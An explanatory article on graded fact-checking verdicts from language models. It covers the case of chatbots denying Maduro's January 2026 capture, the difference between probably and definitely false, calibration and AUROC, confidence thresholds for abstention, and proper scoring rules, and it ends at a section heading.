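# How language models can express degrees of uncertainty and tell "probably false" from "definitely false"

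## What separates "probably false" from "definitely false"

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are language models with further training and, usually, access to web search. People often ask them whether something they have read is true. The simplest reply is "true" or "false". A graded verdict uses more than two levels, such as "definitely false", "probably false", "unresolved", "probably true" and "definitely true".

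"Probably false" means that a claim is more likely false than true but has a real chance of being true. "Definitely false" means that evidence refutes the claim so firmly that the verdict should almost never turn out wrong, say at most 1 time in 100. Readers have a reason to check a "probably false" claim again, but they can stop once they are told it is "definitely false." A model that gives the stronger verdict without the evidence for it misleads its readers, even if the claim turns out to be false.

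### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. Hours after the raid, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Barrett interviewed that day, quotes more of the reply, which blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

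The obvious explanation for the wrong answers is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff in September 2024, and WIRED described the errors as "expected behavior" for such systems. But chatbots can get around the cutoff through retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model. The model then answers from those documents as well as from what it learned in training.

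In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism argue that ChatGPT got WIRED's question wrong because it didn't search the web. When they asked it the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the training cutoff had probably not changed. Live search is slow and expensive, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need it, but they do not disclose how the routing works. A Perplexity spokesman told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation on it. The Tow Center concludes that a company has shipped a defective product if it advertises live search but fails to use it on a plain question about the news.

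A patch could also explain the retest. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after Barrett and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem. If so, the Tow Center tested a repaired system. But other evidence from that day suggests the Tow Center's explanation is the better one. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), also dated 5 January, describes a session in which ChatGPT cited news reports of the capture but treated them as speculation, later called the event fictitious, and at one point denied that Trump was the sitting president. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture. One journalist's session, with his own wording, is thin evidence, but erratic searching would explain why ChatGPT was right for one user and wrong for another on the same day, and a clean patch would not.

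Perplexity also told the user, "If you're seeing sensational claims, they likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Columbia Journalism Review points out that the date in the reply made it technically accurate, but that it still implied someone had fooled the user. Without searching or knowing anything about Venezuela, a model could have given an honest answer by saying that its information ended before the date in question and that it had not looked at the news.

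The chatbots had some reason for suspicion, because misinformation about the capture was circulating. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that some of the viral pictures of the captured president came from Google's AI tools. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, rated such images false while confirming that Maduro was in a New York jail. Many pictures of the capture were fake, so a chatbot that distrusted the whole story would be right about those pictures but wrong about the capture, which did happen.

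The case is also weak evidence of how often chatbots fail now. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign states, while Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models.

### Six states behind one word

ChatGPT worded its answer as a refutation when it only had no information about the subject. At least six situations can lead a model to call a claim false.

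| State | What the checker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Strong evidence against the claim | A viral photo shows Maduro under guard, and a detector finds an AI watermark in it |
| Unlikely | Weak or indirect evidence against it | Half of a group had a vaccine by 1 February, when the count for 31 January was 33% |
| No evidence found | A search that turned up nothing either way | A detail of a minor scientist's childhood that no reference work mentions |
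| Sources in conflict | Real evidence on both sides | Two agencies publish different death tolls for one flood |
| After the cutoff | A memory that ends before the event, and no search | Maduro's capture, for a model with data up to September 2024 |
| Partly wrong | Evidence for one part of the claim and against another | "US forces captured Maduro in March 2026" |

Failing to find support for a claim is far more common than refuting it. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model then split articles into single claims and compared each with evidence. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle the other 30.5%. A checker with only two labels, supported and unsupported, would have marked almost a third of these claims unsupported.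 Wikipedia contradicted only about one in 26 of those, but a reader would naturally assume they were all false.

Even the 1.2% may be too high, because the checking model labeled too many claims as refuted. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts on subjects covered by Wikipedia, split evenly between supported, refuted and insufficient. The corrected totals were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient.

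The more likely a true claim is to leave a trace, the more a lack of reports counts against it. Suppose a checker starts at even odds, and false claims never attract credible reports. If a search would find reports of a true claim 95% of the time, then after an empty search the claim's chance of being true is 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or about 5%. If a search would find them only 20% of the time, the chance is 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44%. With no search at all, it stays at 50%. ChatGPT's mistake matches this last case, because its memory could not have held a report of the raid, so the lack of one was not evidence against it.

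*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) gives examples of models that skip this reasoning. A model with search looked for news of an asteroid hitting the Moon, found nothing conclusive and returned the verdict "false". That inference is reasonable for an asteroid, since observatories around the world would have reported the impact. But the model treated missing evidence as disproof without checking whether evidence should be expected. The same method would fail for a car crash in a small town, which may get no news coverage.

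A model without search made a different kind of error by relying on what sounded plausible. It called a video of a real construction accident fake because it judged the injury, a steel bar through the body, "highly improbable". Most strange stories are false, so low plausibility is weak evidence that a story is false. It can justify only "unlikely", because strange things do happen and people tend to film them. In another case, the model made a mistake about leap years, concluded that 29 February 2024 had never existed, and treated the mistake as a refutation.

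Inference from general knowledge can be sound. The vaccination example in the table comes from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real-world claims with evidence from the web. No source there gives the figure for 1 February. The checker reasons that vaccination does not jump from 33% to 50% overnight. That seems like common sense, but the inference could still be wrong if, say, the earlier count was badly out of date.

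Claims about events after a model's cutoff need the most care, because the model can refute some of them but has no reliable basis for judging others. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) gives the example of a claim about Barron Trump and the Senate. It appeared after the models' cutoffs, but two older facts refute it: he was born in 2006, and senators must be at least 30. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, judged false claims about events it did not know and named its basis for each verdict. In the final set of 240 claims, it cited general knowledge for 122, a familiar conspiracy pattern for 9 and a recalled fact for 1, and marked the other 108 as having no reliable basis. These are the model's own reports, and the 240 claims were selected from 800, so the proportions should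 not be taken as typical. A verdict of "false" alone would not show whether the model could refute a claim or had no reliable basis for judging it.

The danger is easier to see with true claims. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, gathered claims about events of 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's news pages. They kept those that postdated the models' training and that the models got wrong from memory, which left 3,995 claims, all true. Because they selected for errors, this number isn't an error rate, but it does show that there are thousands of errors like the Maduro answer.

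One remedy is to give the model the missing facts, sorted by how well established they are. In the experiments for *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Google's Gemini had to discuss two events later than its training data, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Its instructions included information from major news organisations, divided into confirmed facts, rumours that investigators had debunked, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. The third category lets the model say that something is still unknown instead of calling it true or false.

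The guidelines for human annotators in *VeriTrail* (2025) distinguish conflict between sources from an annotator's own doubt, which are easy to confuse. Annotators may choose "conflicting" only when they have evidence on both sides and find the two sides roughly equally likely. If all the evidence points one way but they aren't sure it is strong enough, they must pick the nearer label and record their doubt by ticking a separate box marked "Uncertain".

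AVeriTeC also has a class for conflicting evidence, alongside supported, refuted and not enough evidence. But that class includes cherry-picked claims, which are technically true and mislead by omission, so it merges two of the six states. This class and "not enough evidence" each cover only about 6% of the test claims, and systems are very bad at both. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) notes that no system scored above 0.1 on either in the second public competition on AVeriTeC.

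Their own experiment, however, shows that "not enough information" can itself be a mistake. They followed the evidence through a fact-checking system built on a small open model. In a setting where finding the evidence was easy, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence did settle. In 33 of these cases, the model had been given the complete evidence. The model itself answered "not enough information" in 15 of them, and automatic rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the right passage and its reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information", which made the error look like a failed search.

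### How wrong, how likely, and on how much evidence

Newspapers have long used graded verdicts, but most of their scales don't measure likelihood. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which it says reflect the relative accuracy of a statement. "Mostly False" is for a statement that has "an element of truth" but leaves out critical facts. PolitiFact used to call this rating "Barely True" and kept the same definition when it changed the name. One reader welcomed the change because the old name suggested that at least half of the information was accurate. The argument was about how much of a statement is true, not how sure the fact-checkers were.

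"Mostly false" describes how much of a claim is true, while "probably false" describes how confident someone is that the claim is false. The claim that US forces captured Maduro in March 2026 is right in most details, so a fact-checker might well call it mostly true, but the sentence as a whole is definitely false because the capture took place in January. A rumour that a minister will resign tonight can't be partly true, because the minister will either resign or stay, but the evidence may support no more than "probably false".

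Some rating scales treat a lack of evidence as a degree of falsehood. Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* grades statements from "True" through "A Stretch" to "False", and the same scale includes "Unfounded" for statements without sufficient evidence, even though these may be entirely true. A model trained on such ratings would learn to make the same mistake.

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The reasonable probability of heads is 1/2 both for a coin that nobody has tossed and for one that came up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (h + 1) / (n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. If each coin then lands heads on its next toss, the estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for the new coin, but only from 0.5 to 0.5005 for the old one.

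A model may give a claim a 50% chance of being true because it has found no evidence, or because it has read ten good reports that split evenly. One more search could settle the matter in the first case but probably won't in the second, so a user deciding whether to keep looking needs to know the reason for the estimate as well as the number.

### Reading a model's confidence

Someone has to measure how sure a model is before the model can report it. Researchers have several ways to measure either internal confidence, which is how sure the model is according to its own computations, or stated confidence, which is how sure it claims to be, expressed in a number or in words.

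The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read its output probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. When the model is asked whether a claim is true, the probability it gives to "true" as the next word measures its confidence. This works less well for longer answers, because the probability of a sentence also depends on its phrasing, and the same fact can be phrased in many ways. A variant avoids this problem by showing the model the answer it wrote, asking whether that answer is true, and reading the probability of "true". Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

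These methods need access that companies often withhold. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reviews methods that use only the model's text. One method is to ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree. A second model can compare the answers in pairs and judge whether one implies or contradicts the other, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as agreement. Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 0.78. Some versions have the model list several candidate answers and divide its confidence among them, with a share for "none of the above". Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on four models and found that none was best overall.

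Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures how stable the answer is, but a stable answer may be wrong. When Sun and colleagues repeatedly asked models for verdicts from memory, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same wrong verdict every time on 32% of the claims in one set, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 34%. Asking a model for a number can also mislead because, as Wang and Zhang observe, the number may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's actual state.

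Much of that style, whether cautious or overconfident, comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant using examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Given the words "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", a pure text predictor will continue with a city, while an assistant can decline to answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 facts that, like this one, change over time. Models trained on examples of good answers declined 54% of the questions and invented an answer to only 5%.

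### Calibration and discrimination

If a model expresses its uncertainty as a number, there are two separate tests of whether that number is good, and the model can pass one and fail the other.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the model is right. Among all the answers to which a perfectly calibrated model gives 80%, exactly 80% are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

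$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

$n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates individual right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

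*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The table compares it with two other hypothetical models, each of which answers ten questions and gets six right.

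| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| Useful | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Boastful | 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 1.00 |

For the useful model there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. The boastful model's numbers are absurd as probabilities, but anyone who knew its habits could use a threshold of 97% to separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix from outside the model, since a formula can convert 95% to a lower figure, but no formula can show which of the constant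 model's ten answers are wrong when they all have the same confidence.

Real models resemble the useful one. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The studies they cite tested models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and better than chance, yet never justify the verdict "definitely false", if no group of its answers is right 99 times out of 100. When such a model assigns a 95% probability that a claim is false, the claim still has a 1 in 20 chance of being true, five times the 1 in 100 that "definitely false" allows. To use that verdict, the model needs a confidence signal that separates nearly certain cases from merely likely ones.

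### Five views of what a model should say

Researchers disagree about what a model should tell people when it is uncertain. One view is that it should answer when its confidence passes a stated threshold and otherwise say that it does not know. A second is that it should give a probability, after training with scoring rules that reward honest estimates. Yona and colleagues hold a third view, that the model's words should match its confidence in each answer, whether or not the answer is right. A fourth is that the model should choose the words that will lead the reader to the right conclusion, which is also a goal of official scales of probability words. A fifth is that it should present the evidence it found and say where the sources disagree.

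## First view: answer above a stated confidence, otherwise abstain

A student who is unsure of an exam answer loses nothing by guessing if a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess for much the same reason. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

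Some of these errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that for facts of this kind, a well-calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of the facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

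A finished assistant can decline to answer, so the proof does not make its hallucinations inevitable. A program that looked up questions in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. In its website summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but says models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

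Post-training could teach models to abstain when they are unsure, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when a search fails to settle the question.

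Researchers have built tests specifically for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think a few more would change little while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. They want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question.

### The threshold rule

Each question would carry an instruction to answer only if the model is more than a fraction $t$ confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

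$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. (The preprint mistakenly prints 2 for 0.75.) At a threshold of 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain and score zero.

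*Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It uses a different scale, on which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$. The same model now expects 0.6 from answering and 0.75 from abstaining, so it should still abstain. To convert a score $U$ on the first scale to a score $R$ on the second, multiply by $1-t$ and add $t$:

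$$R = t + (1-t)\,U$$

A right answer becomes $t + (1-t) = 1$, a wrong one becomes $t - t = 0$, and an abstention becomes $t$. At any one threshold, the two scales rank models in the same order, but they differ in how far a wrong answer scores below an abstention. At a threshold of 0.9, the gap is 9 points on the first scale and 0.9 points on the second.

Some human exams, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, already penalise wrong answers and tell candidates so in advance. Kalai and colleagues think stating the penalty matters because, if a test hides it, a model that answers more often scores better under a mild penalty and one that abstains more often scores better under a harsh penalty, so no single model is best. If the test states the penalty, one model can adjust when it answers and do well at every threshold. Testers can check whether it does by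 comparing its accuracy and error rate across thresholds. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration, and it does not require the model to state any probability.

### What the rule does to a claim

Suppose a model is judging whether a claim is true, with a confidence threshold of 75%. It should answer "false" if the claim is more than 75% likely to be false, "true" if it is more than 75% likely to be true, and "I don't know" otherwise. A claim that is 76% likely to be false gets the same answer as one that is 99.9% likely to be false, although the first has almost a 1 in 4 chance of being true and the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A claim that is 74% likely to be false gets "I don't know", as does a claim about which the model has no information.

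Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores degrees of uncertainty. They call this a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than sorting them only into right and wrong.

The rule could produce degrees, however, if someone asked the model about the same claim at more than one threshold.

| Chance that the claim is false | Answer at 0.5 | Answer at 0.75 | Answer at 0.99 |
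|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | False | False | False |
| 76% | False | False | Don't know |
| 60% | False | Don't know | Don't know |

A claim the model calls "false" even at a threshold of 0.99 counts as definitely false, and one it calls "false" only at lower thresholds counts as probably false. This would give a graded verdict without asking the model for a number or a hedge, but only if the threshold in the prompt affects whether the model answers.

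### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The *Nature* version tests this by putting 4,326 short factual questions to four frontier models under different instructions about abstaining, according to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a guide to its code. Moon's (2026) summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that all four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, as they should. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that abstained on every question.

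On the *Nature* scale, a model's score minus the score for always abstaining equals the share of questions it answers times the difference between its accuracy on those questions and $t$. A model that scores below constant abstention therefore has an accuracy below $t$ on the questions it answers. When told to answer only if they were more than 90% sure, these models adjusted in the right direction, but they were still right less than 90% of the time when they answered.

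Moon's own experiments suggest that even a large rise in abstention may not be caused by the threshold. The main experiments used small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four families (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each at three stages of post-training, for 12 models in total. Moon gave them trivia questions with the scoring rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

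Abstention had little room to rise, since it was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5. But it didn't rise without the extra line either, falling by 5.5 points as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the same increase in threshold changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 points. Four of these models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, so their rates could have risen much more.

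Some models were also inconsistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9, but across five thresholds, one of the 12 models made reversals like this on 40% of questions, and the average was 13.5%. If a graded verdict were built from several thresholds, such a model would label some claims "false" under the strict standard and "don't know" under the lenient one.

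Moon ran another experiment to test whether the models failed because they did not know their own chances of being right. The prompt gave the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, and the model only had to choose whether to give the answer. On Moon's measure of response to the threshold, where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but how often they abstained on ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold.

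These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) tested ten models, several of them commercial: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemma-3n, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. All predate the leading models of late 2026. The prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which they were usually wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

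This looks worse than the *Nature* result, and the prompts may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out that a 100-point penalty means a 99% threshold, whereas Kalai and colleagues' wording states the threshold. But Moon used that wording and his models didn't respond to the threshold, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Size probably matters too, because in three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability.

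*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a prompt that rewards abstention. The prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asks for a confidence figure and lists five norms, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The main tests used GPT-5 mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. Further tests added GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-4B. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway to see whether it would have been right. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. It abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, so it was not abstaining at random.

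Even so, the models did not follow the payoffs. Answering has an expected value of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which exceeds the 0.4 points for abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.7, so fewer than 30% of the answers should have been wrong. Instead, 36% were wrong for GPT-5 mini, 32% for Gemini and 52% for Llama. Their answers earned an average of 0.29, 0.36 and −0.03 points respectively, so all three would have scored more by always abstaining, as would the four models in the *Nature* test.

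More extreme payoffs make the mismatch obvious. Using GPT-5 mini and a prompt without the norms, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 42% to 43%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40, that share fell to 29%. But with 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, the model would have scored highest by always abstaining, and it still gave 68% of the answers it had right. It seems to become more careful when abstaining is rewarded, without calculating which choice would score more.

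### Applying the threshold from outside

If a model doesn't apply a confidence threshold itself, software can do so by replacing each answer whose confidence is too low with "I don't know". Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have changed their results, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, it would have improved every model's score. GPT-5-mini's score, divided by one plus the penalty to make different penalties comparable, would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. However, all ten models would still have scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was much too high for the software to catch enough of the errors. Gemini-2.5-Flash's stated confidence averaged 85%, with a calibration error of 0.73.

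Moon first corrected the confidence figures. He took the probability that each of the 12 small models assigned to "true" when judging its own answer, and used questions with known answers to convert it into a realistic estimate of the answer's chance of being right. The results changed with the threshold only after this correction.

| Threshold | Share of questions answered | Share of those answers that were right |
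|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

The correction did not carry over reliably to other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and applied it to PopQA, the models again scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than they would have by always abstaining. A company using this method would need labelled examples similar to its users' questions, which are hard to get for claims about today's news.

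Another option is to change the training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a reward for "I don't know". The size of the reward controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate rewards cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. Training this way sets one level of caution for the whole model, and it is harder to teach a model to adjust to whatever threshold the prompt states.

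Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made this version answer 93% of questions at 0.75. These were small training runs on one small model, so they don't show that the leading companies would fail at this.

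### The cost in good answers

Yona and colleagues object to the rule even if models could follow it perfectly. They give the example of a model with 60% confidence in every answer. At a threshold of 75%, it would always abstain, and the 60% of its answers that are right would be lost. They would rather it answered with a hedge.

They estimated the loss by simulating 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. The simulated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71, near the low end of the range they report for real models. To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, which they say no published method reaches on questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

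The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Out of 100 questions, the model with an AUROC of 0.71 would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers would still be wrong.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the target need not be so strict, because the threshold can be lowered where errors do little harm. Someone trying to remember the name of a film can try a wrong suggestion and move on, so a threshold of 0.5 or less is fine. A question about mixing two medicines calls for a much higher one. Using the distributions from Yona and colleagues' simulation, we can calculate what would be lost at each threshold with an AUROC of 0.71.

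| Threshold | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 97% |
| 0.99 | More than 99.99% | More than 99.99% |

The reply works well for low thresholds. At 0.5, the model loses very few good answers, although it still makes four-fifths of its errors. The reply doesn't help with "definitely false", which needs a threshold of about 0.99, where the simulated model answers almost nothing. The last row depends heavily on the shape Yona and colleagues assumed for the top of the confidence scale, and real models surely do better on famous facts such as Einstein's birthday.

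Someone also has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty for an error to the harm it would do, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For a benchmark, they accept somewhat arbitrary or even random thresholds, as long as the instructions state them. A chatbot has no such instructions, since people who ask whether a rumour is true don't usually say how much harm a mistake would do. If the rumour is 80% likely to be false, a chatbot with a single threshold of 0.75 will answer "false" to everyone. That level of confidence may be enough for a reader deciding whether to ignore the rumour, but not for an editor about to print a denial.

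## Second view: state a probability, trained with scoring rules

A probability can distinguish between claims that a single threshold would group together as "false". If a chatbot says a rumour has a 20% chance of being true, each reader can apply their own threshold, and the chatbot doesn't need to know how they will use the answer. People may not interpret the number as intended, but it still has a definite meaning, since about one in five of the rumours rated 20% should turn out to be true.

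Training models to state such numbers goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to give its confidence in an answer. They used the model's average accuracy on groups of similar questions as the target. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *ConfTuner* that this treats all the questions in a group as equivalent. Newer methods need no target confidence. They score the stated number against whether the answer was right, using a rule that gives the model its best average score when it states the probability it actually assigns to being right.

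### Scores that make honesty pay

Such rules are called proper scoring rules, and two of them dominate this research. Let $q$ be the stated probability that a claim is true, and let $a$ be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better:

$$\text{Brier score} = (a-q)^2$$

$$\text{Log score} = -a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

A model that gives a claim a 10% chance of being true gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the claim is false and 0.81 if it is true. Its log loss is 0.11 if the claim is false and 2.30 if it is true.

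Now suppose the claim's real chance of being true, given everything the model knows, is $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $q=p$, so the model gets the best expected score by honestly stating $p$. For the log score, the slope of the expected score is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$. It is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above $p$, so the minimum is again at $p$.

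Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and the model's penalty is the absolute difference between $a$ and $q$. Stating 10% gives an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while stating 0% gives only 0.10. A model trained this way would learn to say "definitely false" when it should say "probably false". Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.09 for stating 10% and 0.10 for stating 0%, so the honest answer scores slightly better.

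### Adding the Brier score to reinforcement learning

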